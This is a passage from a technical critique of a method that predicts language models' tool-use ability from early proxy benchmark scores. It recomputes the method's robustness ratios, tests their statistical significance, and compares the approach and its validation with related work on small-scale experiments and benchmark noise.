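| A | 30 billion | 31.18 | 43.83 | 25.20 | 48.38 | 31.78 | 21.48 |
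| B | 30 billion | 30.36 | 44.68 | 24.82 | 45.85 | 32.99 | 23.43 |
| C | 30 billion | 32.26 | 46.52 | 25.05 | 46.36 | 32.05 | 23.63 |
| D | 100 billion | 35.73 | 52.20 | 24.75 | 46.38 | 41.00 | 30.00 |
| E | 100 billion | 46.47 | 71.98 | 26.13 | 53.50 | 45.32 | 36.05 |
| F | 100 billion | 37.97 | 50.15 | 25.31 | 46.86 | 34.32 | 30.18 |
| G | 100 billion | 26.40 | 51.46 | 25.44 | 51.56 | 40.27 | 46.05 |
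| H | 100 billion | 40.93 | 48.01 | 24.53 | 46.01 | 32.57 | 33.30 |

### Published and recomputed ratios

Some of the paper's robustness scores do not match those calculated from these model scores. The next table compares the printed variances and ratios with the values the formula gives for each task's eight published scores.

| Task | Printed V(chance) | Printed V(data) | Printed R | Recomputed V(chance) | Recomputed V(data) | Recomputed R |
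|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.91 | 51.97 | 57.23 | 0.91 | 54.70 | 60 |
| CHID | 11.27 | 577.55 | 51.43 | 1.89 | 95.20 | 50 |
| CMMLU | 0.04 | 3.49 | 10.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10.8 |
| RTE | 1.71 | 8.37 | 4.90 | 1.79 | 11.77 | 6.6 |
| CMNLI | 0.40 | 1.18 | 2.94 | 0.40 | 27.09 | 67 |
| OCNLI | 8.23 | 7.20 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 43.57 | 31 |

CMNLI shows the problem most clearly. Models D to H score 41.00, 45.32, 34.32, 40.27 and 32.57, which gives a mean of 38.70 and a sample variance of 27.09. The printed variance of 1.18 would mean that the scores typically lie about one point from their mean, but the highest and lowest are almost 13 points apart. For OCNLI, the printed chance variance of 8.23 is too large, because the scores of 21.48, 23.43 and 23.63 have a sample variance of 1.41.

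Both variances printed for CHID are about six times too large, so the error mostly cancels in their ratio. For CMMLU, the printed ratio agrees with the model scores but not with the printed variances, since 3.49 divided by 0.04 is about 87. Zhang and colleagues may have computed some of the variances from a different set of scores and never updated them. The model scores could also be wrong, in which case the recomputed column is wrong too.

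If the model scores are right, CMNLI and OCNLI, the two least robust tasks in the paper, become first and fourth of six. Zhang and colleagues also write that RTE resists noise best among the three inference tasks, but the recomputed ratios make it the worst of the three. These errors also affect the final forecast, because the robustness score helps set each task's weight.

Zhang and colleagues describe discarding candidate tasks that score below a threshold, but they don't give the threshold, and they kept all six tasks for the forecasts. These include OCNLI, whose reported ratio of 0.88 means that the data made no more difference than chance.

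### How much eight models can show

A variance estimated from three numbers is very uncertain, and dividing by it makes the ratio more so. The standard check is the F-test, which gives the distribution of R when the data source has no effect and scores vary normally. With five models in one set and three in the other, the probability that R exceeds a value *x* by luck is

1 − (2x / (2x + 1))²

This reaches 5% at *x* = 19.25, so a ratio below about 19 is weak evidence that the data matters. The recomputed ratios for CMNLI, C3, CHID and OCNLI are above that threshold, but CMMLU's 10.8 would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and RTE's 6.6 about 14% of the time. Of the printed ratios, only those for C3 and CHID are above the threshold.

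A task that passes the test probably has a true ratio above 1, but the size of that ratio is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 3 to about 420 for C3 and from 0.3 to 46 for RTE. All six intervals include 10, so the data can't support a ranking of the tasks by robustness, and whether CMNLI or C3 comes first matters less than it might seem.

Two more 30-billion-token runs would have made five models in each set instead of five and three, lowering the 5% mark from 19 to 6.4. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so these runs would have added about a tenth to the experiment's compute. The whole experiment used under 2% of the compute that Zhang and colleagues later used to train an 18-billion-parameter model on 3.6 trillion tokens.

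A single model can also produce most of the variance. On CHID, model E scored 71.98 and the other four scored between 48 and 52. Without E, CHID's ratio falls from 50 to 1.8, and the task, which had ranked third, barely distinguishes differences between data sources from chance. C3's ratio, however, stays above 20 whichever of the five models is left out. Model E also had the highest score on five of the six tasks, so much of what the experiment measured may be something unusual about its data source.

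Five of the six tasks are in Chinese, but RefinedWeb and BooksCorpus are in English and CodeParrot is mostly code. Differences in score could therefore come from how much stray Chinese text each source contains, which has little to do with tool use. The sources also differ far more than the recipes a developer usually has to choose between. A task that separates a model trained on code from one trained on encyclopedia articles may not separate two models whose training data differs only in the setting of a quality filter.

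The two sets also differ in how long they trained. If the letters follow the order in which the paper lists the datasets, model D trained on the same source as A, B and C, for 100 billion tokens instead of 30 billion. D beats their average by 4 points on C3, 7 on OCNLI and CHID, and nearly 9 on CMNLI. Scores were therefore still changing quickly at 30 billion tokens, and chance variation may have been larger or smaller by 100 billion. The ratio compares data effects at one stage of training with noise at another. Training A, B and C to 100 billion tokens would have removed this mismatch.

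### Ratios for tasks at chance level

The formula can give a large ratio because the models used to estimate chance variance haven't learned the task, and adding more models wouldn't fix this. CMNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%, and models A, B and C scored between 31.8 and 33.0. They had probably learned nothing about the task. Models in that state often give the same answer to nearly every question, so they all score about the share of questions for which that answer is right. This makes the chance variance tiny and the ratio large. CMNLI has the highest recomputed ratio partly because the three models in the denominator all scored near chance.

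CMMLU scores are at chance in both sets, with all eight between 24.5% and 26.1% on four-option questions. A developer who used them to pick a data source would be relying on a gap of at most 1.6 points between models that can't do the task. RTE scores are also near chance, at 46% to 54% on questions with two possible answers. On OCNLI, models A to C score 21% to 24%, while guessing would score about 33%. A score that far below chance usually points to a fault in how the test reads or compares answers, and the variance of such scores is a poor measure of learning.

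Small models most plausibly showed some ability on CHID and C3. The case for C3 is marginal, because models A, B and C scored 30% to 32% on questions with up to four options, where guessing would score at least 25%. A test of proxies should first check that scores are above chance and then compare variances.

### Other tests of an early score

Developers of training datasets face the same problem, because they compare versions of a dataset by training small models on each. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) set out criteria for "early-signal" tasks, which are benchmarks that give useful comparisons after only a few tens of billions of training tokens. They trained separate models for each of nine languages, with 1.46 billion parameters per model, slightly fewer than Zhang and colleagues' 1.8 billion.

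| Criterion | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Spearman correlation between training step and score, averaged over models | 0.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean score of four models that differ by chance, divided by their standard deviation | 20 |
| Non-randomness | The best model's margin over chance, divided by the noise near the end of training | 3 |
| Ordering consistency | Kendall correlation between the models' rankings at one checkpoint and the next | none |

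Penedo and colleagues tried 197 benchmarks and kept 84, applying their thresholds with some slack. They exempted generative tasks, where the model writes its answer, from the signal-to-noise threshold because these tasks were noisier, and they kept the Chinese part of AGIEval despite its monotonicity of 0.46. They also measured ordering consistency but couldn't find a reliable threshold for it.

They estimate noise with four models, two trained on one random sample of web text and two on another. The models in each pair used different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices in training). The noise estimate therefore covers the effect of shuffling and also the effect of which documents were sampled, which Zhang and colleagues' estimate leaves out.

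The name "signal-to-noise ratio" is misleading here because the "signal" is only the average score. Scoring models A, B and C this way gives CMMLU a ratio well over 100, by far the highest of the six tasks, since all three models sit almost exactly at 25%, which is chance level. The non-randomness criterion is meant to exclude tasks like this.

C3 and CMMLU both pass all of Penedo and colleagues' criteria for Chinese. CMMLU has a monotonicity of 0.91 and beats chance by about 22 times the noise. There are two likely reasons why these results differ from those of a slightly larger model, whose scores stayed at 25%. Penedo and colleagues trained on Chinese text, and they scored multiple-choice questions by the probability that the model gives to the full text of each option. They used this scoring method because earlier work had found that models asked to reply with a letter score at random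 early in training. The same benchmark can therefore be a good or a useless proxy depending on the training data and the scoring, so a robustness score for CMMLU applies only to the setup in which it was measured.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) directly tested whether small experiments give the right answer, which noise alone does not determine. It used existing models trained on 25 corpora, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. For every pair of corpora, it checked whether the corpus that was better for the small models was also better for the 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this was true. It equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient, and guessing gives 50%.

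They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, shows why both parts matter. Its scores vary little from one checkpoint to the next, but models trained on different corpora also score almost the same on it. ARC Challenge (ARC-c in the candidate pool) separates the corpora well but is noisy, and one model's score varied by up to 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

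When 150-million-parameter models were used to predict results for 1-billion-parameter models, decision accuracy on math benchmarks was about chance, at 46% on GSM8K and 51% on a version of MATH. Although GSM8K had one of the highest relevance scores for tool use, Zhang and colleagues were probably right to pass over it. A high signal-to-noise ratio can also be misleading. SQuAD, a reading test, had one of the highest ratios among the 1-billion-parameter models, but its decision accuracy was 60%.

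Estimating noise from a model's final checkpoints takes much less compute than training extra models. To test this method, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the noise over the final checkpoints explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Zhang and colleagues could have used this method to fix their mismatch in training length, by estimating the noise for each of their five 100-billion-token models from its last few checkpoints.

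Averaging those last checkpoints also makes the comparison less noisy. It raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, though on individual benchmarks the change was mostly under a point and sometimes negative. Smoothing the scores over time also made it easier to tell, partway through training, which of two models would finish ahead, which is the judgment someone has to make when using proxy scores from early checkpoints.

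A subset of a benchmark can work better than the full benchmark. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratios, gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. Heineman and colleagues suspect that low ratios are a sign of bad questions, because ten of the 20 subjects that an earlier audit found most error-ridden were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence at best, since two random lists of 20 subjects would share about seven on average.

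Model developers already choose benchmarks this way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation suite that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers wanted to make decisions using small models, but these scored at chance on some tasks and differed by less than the noise on others. They averaged scores across tasks that test similar abilities, used different metrics for the smallest models, and added questions to noisy benchmarks or dropped them. The dropped benchmarks included yes-or-no tasks such as BoolQ, on which a model can swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no from one checkpoint to the next. RTE also has only two answers, and it has the lowest recomputed robustness score of the six.

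*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, tested ten benchmarks for how noisy their scores were across checkpoints and how closely they followed training progress. It dropped four as unreliable, including IndicXNLI, an inference task. Half of Zhang and colleagues' proxies (CMNLI, OCNLI and RTE) are also inference tasks, though not in Hindi.

All of these tests measure whether a benchmark's own comparisons are stable. A decision accuracy of 90% on MMLU means that ranking corpora by small models' MMLU scores gives much the same order as ranking them by large models' scores. Evidence linking MMLU to tool use has to come from the relevance score.

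### Learning rates and tuning in small models

Small models can also give a stable answer that is wrong for the large one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step, can reverse which dataset looks better. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At the lower of two commonly used learning rates, DCLM gave better validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) and a better average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the other version did better. The reversal held over three random seeds, so it is not the kind of noise that would show up in a robustness score.

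Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, *g* the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), *g*ᵥ the gradient of the validation loss, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. One step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (gᵥ · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and the second measures how much the step overshoots because the loss surface curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset P has an alignment *g*ᵥ · *g* of 1.0 and a curvature term *g*ᵀ*Hg* of 20, while dataset Q has 0.8 and 8. At η = 0.01, P looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0090, compared with 0.0076 for Q. At η = 0.05, Q looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.030, compared with 0.025 for P.

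At a very small learning rate the second term almost vanishes and only alignment matters. Wang and colleagues argue that ranking datasets by alignment gives much the same order for small and large models. They prove a version of this for random-feature models, a kind of network simple enough to analyze mathematically, but not for language models.

Their experiment covered 23 data recipes, which differed in domain mix, quality filters and removal of duplicates. They trained small models of 70 and 125 million parameters on each recipe and compared the resulting rankings with those of much larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned each large model separately for each recipe, because a team that adopts a recipe will tune for it. This took more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models used standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between their rankings and the large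 models' was below 0.75. At learning rates well below 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model. Choosing a recipe at standard learning rates could raise validation loss by more than 0.25.

Wang and colleagues recommend a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than usual. This might not suit proxy tasks, since the model would learn less from the same number of tokens, and a proxy is useful only if the model scores above chance on it. Rankings improved on nearly all of the benchmarks they tried, but those were fairly easy ones such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. It is unclear whether a model trained this way would score above chance on CMMLU or C3.

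The finding also affects the robustness score. Zhang and colleagues trained all eight models with identical settings, so V(data) partly reflects how well those settings suited each data source. A model could score low because the learning rate was wrong for its source, and the low score would still count as evidence that the task responds to data quality.

Small models are especially prone to this problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models from 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data, to the best runs at the smaller sizes. When they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was visible but imprecise. They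 got an accurate one only with 256.

Good hyperparameter settings are rarer in smaller models. Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries would find at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A 95% chance of finding one requires 37 tries at 4 million parameters and 10 at 134 million. If a developer trains each small model once, with settings borrowed from a larger model, differences between the results may reflect how badly each model is tuned.

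Zhang and colleagues' models are much larger than these, so they are probably less sensitive, although Lourie and colleagues didn't test models with 1.8 billion parameters. For small models, Lourie and colleagues recommend searching hundreds of settings, while Wang and colleagues recommend skipping the search and using a tiny learning rate, but the two groups are answering different questions. Lourie and colleagues hold the data fixed and compare model designs, such as where to place the normalization layers, and they expect that comparing datasets will need different techniques. A developer who uses proxy tasks to choose between data mixtures is closer to the situation Wang and colleagues studied. A developer choosing a learning-rate schedule can't fix the learning rate at a tiny value, because that is what they are testing.

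## Combining proxy scores into a forecast and checking it

Zhang and colleagues score each training recipe early on the six proxy tasks they kept, then rank the recipes by a weighted average of the scores. To check the ranking, they fine-tune the models, run them on tool-use benchmarks, and count how many pairs of recipes the average had put in the wrong order.

### From two scores to one weight

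A task stays in the set only if its relevance score *C* and its robustness score *R* both reach a minimum. Each remaining task *j* then gets a raw score

Sⱼ = Cⱼ × f(Rⱼ), with f(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kR))

The function *f* is a sigmoid, a curve that levels off at 1, and the constant *k* sets how soon it does so. Dividing each raw score by the sum of them all gives weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = Sⱼ / Σᵢ Sᵢ

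The forecast for a recipe *c* is the weighted sum of its early proxy scores *g*ⱼ(*c*):

F(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(c)

The method applies a sigmoid because the published robustness scores range from 0.88 to 57. Multiplying by the raw scores would give C3 (reading comprehension) 65 times the weight of OCNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), even if both were equally relevant to tool use. How much the sigmoid reduces this gap depends on *k*.

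| Task | Published robustness score | f(R) if k = 1 | f(R) if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 57.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CHID | 51.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CMMLU | 10.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RTE | 4.90 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| CMNLI | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| OCNLI | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

For any positive *R* the sigmoid is above 0.5, so a task whose scores were pure noise would keep more than half of the weight set by its relevance unless the threshold removed it. The lowest robustness score recomputed from the published model scores is 6.6, so at *k* = 1 all six sigmoid values would be above 0.99 and the robustness test would have almost no effect on the forecast.

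Neither paper gives *k*, the thresholds or the final weights. But in 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported all six proxy scores and the weighted total for seven checkpoints, which is enough to solve for the weights. The weights are about 0.22 each for C3, CHID (idioms) and CMMLU (exam questions), 0.15 for CMNLI, 0.12 for RTE and 0.07 for OCNLI. These values reproduce all seven totals to within 0.1.

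The equal weights on CHID and CMMLU are misleading because the sum uses raw percentages. Across the five models in the 2024 test, the standard deviation is 3.2 points for CHID scores and 0.3 for CMMLU scores. CMMLU therefore adds almost the same amount to every model's total, and CHID has about nine times as much influence on the ranking. Zhang and colleagues normalized the scores when choosing the tasks, but not when adding the scores together.

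### A worked example

One comparison in the 2024 paper is about learning-rate annealing. Two models trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, but for one of them, Zhang and colleagues switched schedules at 2.6 trillion tokens and gradually lowered the rate to zero over the last trillion. The next table shows both models' scores at 3.2 trillion tokens. Its last column multiplies each difference in score by the task's weight.

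| Task | Weight | Annealed | Not annealed | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.22 | 51.34 | 50.68 | +0.66 | +0.145 |
| CHID | 0.22 | 80.82 | 78.52 | +2.30 | +0.506 |
| CMMLU | 0.22 | 25.46 | 25.44 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| CMNLI | 0.15 | 32.71 | 33.07 | −0.36 | −0.054 |
| RTE | 0.12 | 49.46 | 52.35 | −2.89 | −0.347 |
| OCNLI | 0.07 | 36.57 | 36.47 | +0.10 | +0.007 |

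The weighted differences add up to 0.26 in favor of annealing, which matches the published totals of 48.03 and 47.77. With equal weights, the model without annealing leads instead, 46.09 to 46.06. At 3.6 trillion tokens, the RTE gap grows to 4.3 points. The model without annealing then leads by 0.16 with equal weights, but the annealed model still leads by 0.22 with the published weights.

The weighted forecast was right. After fine-tuning, the annealed model scored 23.86 on T-Eval and the other 22.76.

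But the two largest differences point in opposite directions, and the one on RTE is probably noise. Both models score about 50% on RTE, which is chance, and in the robustness experiment, three models that differed only by chance were up to 2.5 points apart on it. CMMLU and CMNLI scores are also at chance, about 25% and 33%, even after trillions of tokens. About half of the total weight is therefore on tasks these models can't do. If a developer had dropped those three tasks and averaged C3, CHID and OCNLI with equal weights, annealing would have scored a full point higher.

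The 2024 paper describes these as 18-billion-parameter models. This is almost certainly a misprint for 1.8 billion, because the 2026 paper gives identical proxy totals and T-Eval scores for a 1.8-billion-parameter model. If so, the eight models in the robustness experiment used about 16% as much compute as one such run, rather than the 2% implied by the larger size.

### Five models in 2024

The 2024 test adds three models to this pair. They differ in training data, and Zhang and colleagues measured their proxy scores after each had trained on 500 billion tokens. For the first model, they chose the text with the lowest perplexity (the text most predictable to a language model). For the second, they applied strict quality filters, and for the third, they applied the same filters and then widened the range of sources. They tested all five models on T-Eval after fine-tuning them.

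| Model | Training tokens | T-Eval | Weighted proxy score | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed | 3,600 billion | 23.86 | 47.91 | 3.57 |
| Not annealed | 3,600 billion | 22.76 | 47.69 | 3.48 |
| Filtered | 500 billion | 17.43 | 45.40 | 3.98 |
| Filtered and diverse | 500 billion | 17.02 | 45.57 | 4.03 |
| Low perplexity | 500 billion | 15.47 | 45.01 | 3.55 |

The proxy score ranks one of the ten pairs of models in the wrong order (the two filtered models), while perplexity ranks four in the wrong order. A random ordering of five models would get at most one pair wrong about 4% of the time (5 of 120 orders), so the result looks fairly strong.

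It is weaker than that, because the models did not train for equal lengths. Six of the ten pairs compare a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with one trained on 500 billion, and training length alone is enough to guess which is better. Only four pairs compare recipes at equal training: the three pairs among the 500-billion-token models and the annealing pair. The proxy score gets three of these four right. Ordering the models at random within each training length would do at least as well a third of the time.

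Perplexity does worse on the same four pairs, ranking three in the wrong order. It also ranks the low-perplexity model above the annealed one, which had seven times as much training. This failure is plausible and a useful warning, because a developer who chooses training text that is easy to predict may well get a model with low perplexity and few other advantages. However, the evidence comes from only one run per recipe.

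Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of the forecast. The first used only chat models, the second used only base models, and the third used chat models for dialogue tasks and base models for the prediction. These versions reversed two, four and one of the ten pairs, respectively, and the headline result is the best of the three. If the versions were independent random orders, at least one would reverse no more than one pair about 12% of the time. They aren't independent, so the probability is between 4% and 12%.

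In this test, the weighted sum of six tasks ranks the five models no better than CHID or C3 alone. CHID gives the same order as the weighted sum, with the same reversed pair. C3 also reverses one pair, but a different one.

OCNLI causes the reversed pair. The diverse model beats the filtered one by 5.1 points on that task, which adds about 0.34 to its total, but it leads by only 0.17 overall. Without OCNLI, the filtered model would be ahead and the forecast would have no reversed pairs. OCNLI also has the lowest published robustness score, 0.88, so any sensible threshold would have removed it, though the recomputed score of 31 would have kept it. One pair is too little evidence to decide whether OCNLI belongs in the set, but it shows that a single doubtful task can change the forecast when margins are this narrow.

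The 2024 test also predicts only a short way ahead. The 500-billion-token models have far lower T-Eval scores than the fully trained ones, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have fine-tuned them without further pretraining. For all five models, then, the proxy scores and the T-Eval scores come from about the same stage of pretraining, with fine-tuning in between.

### Six recipes at two sizes in 2026

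The 2026 test is better designed. Zhang and colleagues combined two learning-rate schedules (cosine, and cosine with annealing at the end) with three data filters (low perplexity, multi-criteria filtering for safety and educational level, and the same multi-criteria filtering with balanced sources). They trained a model with each of the six resulting recipes on 3.6 trillion tokens, at both 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured proxy scores at four checkpoints.

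Zhang and colleagues also added a second target, *CIBench* (2024), which tests whether a model can do data-science tasks with a Python code interpreter, both on its own and with human help. They kept the weights they had derived for T-Eval, so this tests whether the forecast works for a tool-use benchmark they had not used to choose the proxies.

Six recipes make 15 pairs, and a random order reverses 7.5 of them on average. The table gives the number of reversed pairs.

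| Checkpoint | Share of pretraining | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 14% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 67% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 89% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion | 100% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts at 3.2 and 3.6 trillion tokens are much better than chance. A random order of six items has at most one reversed pair less than 1% of the time. Five reversed pairs is unimpressive, since a random order has five or fewer 23% of the time.

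However, the early numbers are partly an artifact of how Zhang and colleagues count ties. At 0.5 and 2.4 trillion tokens, the cosine and annealed versions of each data recipe have identical proxy scores (both 45.57 in one case) because they are the same model. In the 2024 description, annealing starts at 2.6 trillion tokens, so there is only one run per data recipe before then. Each size therefore has three tied pairs, and the paper counts all three as reversed.

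Of the 12 pairs that the forecast could order at 0.5 trillion tokens, it got 10 right at 1.8 billion parameters and all 12 right at 7 billion, on both benchmarks. To explain the early results, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effects of data become predictable earlier in training than the effects of optimization choices. The simpler explanation is that a checkpoint can't contain information about a choice that nobody has made yet. Making such a choice after the checkpoint also conflicts with one of the method's stated assumptions, that the hyperparameters stay fixed from the checkpoint to the end of training.

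The 12 pairs come from only three distinct models, so the early forecast ranks just three data recipes. That ranking was correct at both sizes on T-Eval, which would happen by chance one time in 36. At 1.8 billion parameters, balanced sources gave the best model under either schedule, but at 7 billion, multi-criteria filtering did. The proxy scores reflected this difference as early as 0.5 trillion tokens. This is the best evidence in either paper that the method works, because a fixed rule about which data is best would have been wrong at one of the two sizes.

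The final results are less independent than they appear in the table. The 1.8-billion-parameter half of the test includes the 2024 runs, on which Zhang and colleagues had already compared versions of the forecast. The 7-billion-parameter half is new, but 8 of its 15 pairs are easy to rank because the two low-perplexity recipes score at least 1.4 points below the other four on T-Eval. The forecast ranks six of the other seven pairs correctly, and randomly ordering the recipes within each group would do at least as well about 10% of the time.

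Some of the margins are also tiny. At 3.6 trillion tokens, two of the 15 pairs at 1.8 billion parameters have proxy score gaps of 0.03 and 0.05. At 3.2 trillion, the one reversed pair had a gap of 0.01.

### Noise in the measured order

Checking the forecast requires a reliable ranking of the models, and the T-Eval ranking may not be reliable. The six 1.8-billion-parameter models score between 21.90 and 23.86 on T-Eval, with gaps between neighbors of 0.05 to 0.66, and Zhang and colleagues trained each recipe only once. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models three times per recipe and found that, for some recipes, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points on most of their benchmarks. Those benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and T-Eval may be more or less noisy. If it is similarly noisy, a second set of runs could easily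 rank the six recipes differently.

This noise doesn't make the forecast's success an accident. If the T-Eval differences came only from luck in fine-tuning, proxy scores measured beforehand could not have matched the order with no reversed pairs. It is more likely that some runs had lucky pretraining, which would raise their scores on both the proxies and T-Eval. The forecast would then correctly pick the better model without showing that its recipe was better. That is enough for a developer who plans to finish and release that run, but not for one who wants to reuse the recipe in a new, larger run.

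The two target benchmarks also order 2 of the 15 pairs differently at each size, so any forecast must reverse at least two pairs across both benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter forecast reaches this minimum, with one reversed pair on each. At 1.8 billion parameters, the forecast matches T-Eval's order exactly, so its two reversed pairs on CIBench are the pairs that the benchmarks order differently. One of those pairs differs by 0.02 points.

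*DataDecide* reports the kind of larger test needed here, though not for tool use. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ranked the recipes by the average of three runs at 1 billion parameters, and a ranking from 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 recipe pairs in the same order. Partly trained models gave decisions as good as smaller, fully trained models that had used the same compute, which supports using early checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues' early forecast got 10 of 12 untied pairs right in one case and all 12 in the other, which is similar or better, but it covered far fewer recipes.

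### Ablations and baselines

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that leave out one part and with simpler methods. Each number is again a count of reversed pairs out of 15. The full method's row matches its results at 3.6 trillion tokens, so the comparison seems to apply to the end of pretraining.

| Method | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
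| Full method | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Without relevance scores | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Without robustness scores | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain average of proxy scores | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Validation perplexity | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The weights clearly matter in this test, and also in the worked example, where a plain average gets the annealing comparison wrong. But the full method does far better than a version with slightly different weights, and a method that needs exact weights to succeed may not do as well on new models. The weights also depend on relevance scores from a list that changed a lot when the sample of models changed, and on robustness scores that don't match the published data.

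It is also odd that a plain average does about as badly as a version without relevance scores, and that dropping the robustness scores loses two to four pairs. At *k* = 1, removing the sigmoid would change most weights by only about a hundredth. Either *k* is much smaller, or the ablated versions differ from the full method in some other way. The task-by-task scores for the other recipes would show which, but Zhang and colleagues published them only for the runs in the 2024 paper.

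The baselines look weak. Scaling-law extrapolation reverses 10, 8, 10 and 11 pairs, which is worse than ordering the recipes at random. Zhang and colleagues do not say which quantity they extrapolated or from which checkpoints. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to small models trained on each data recipe. None beat simply ranking models of one size, but the best was about as accurate for the same compute, so scaling laws fitted with some care do much better than chance at ordering recipes.

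The poor result for perplexity has better support. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark scores. These models came from different families, and loss is an especially poor guide for comparing models across families, so the comparison with six recipes from one laboratory is only rough.

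Patel and colleagues also have a better way of setting weights. They gave each model expert-written solutions and computed 80 statistics measuring how well it predicted each next token. They then fitted the weights by training a ranking model on pairs of models, using four of the six benchmarks, and checked the resulting ranking of models on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 ways of choosing which two to leave out.

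| How Patel and colleagues ranked the models | Average Spearman correlation on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum of all 80 statistics | 0.81 |

When Patel and colleagues chose three statistics with all the benchmark scores in view, the correlation was 0.88. The drop from 0.88 to 0.78 is a rough estimate of how much hindsight can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues picked the best of three versions after seeing the T-Eval scores, so their 2024 result is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason. Held-out checks would be harder for them because they have only two target benchmarks and a handful of recipes. Patel and colleagues did not test agent tasks or tool use, so it is unknown whether fitted weights would beat the formula on those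 tasks.

The simplest and most useful missing baseline is to fine-tune the early checkpoint and run T-Eval on it directly. Fine-tuning with LoRA for five passes takes little compute compared with pretraining, and a fine-tuned model can produce well-formed tool calls. The 2024 paper includes this measurement for three of the recipes, since the 500-billion-token models in that test are the same ones that appear at 0.5 trillion tokens in the 2026 paper. In this early test, the filtered model scored higher than the diverse one, 17.43 to 17.02. By the end of pretraining the diverse model was ahead, 22.76 to 22.30 without annealing and 23.86 to 23.20 with it.

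The proxy scores at 500 billion tokens already had the diverse model ahead. So the pair that counts as the forecast's only error in 2024 counts as a success in 2026, when the comparison is with the final models. On this one pair, the proxies predicted the final result better than an early T-Eval score did. The gaps are under a point and may be noise, but the comparison is worth repeating with more recipes because the case for using proxies depends on it.

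Those same scores raise doubt about whether tool use is emergent in these models. Zhang and colleagues describe the ability as negligible before fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned after 500 billion tokens of pretraining already scores 15 to 17 on T-Eval, and one fine-tuned after 3.6 trillion scores 22 to 24. This looks more like gradual improvement than a jump, though two points can't establish the shape of a curve. Much of the apparent suddenness may come from testing base models in a format they can't follow.

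### What the two tests forecast

In both tests, the forecast ranks training recipes for models of one size. Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes ranking tool-use ability "long before it arises", but the most accurate forecasts came from checkpoints that had completed 89% or 100% of pretraining, and the ability arose in the fine-tuning that followed. The results at 14% of pretraining are interesting, but they cover only the choice of data and rank only three data recipes.

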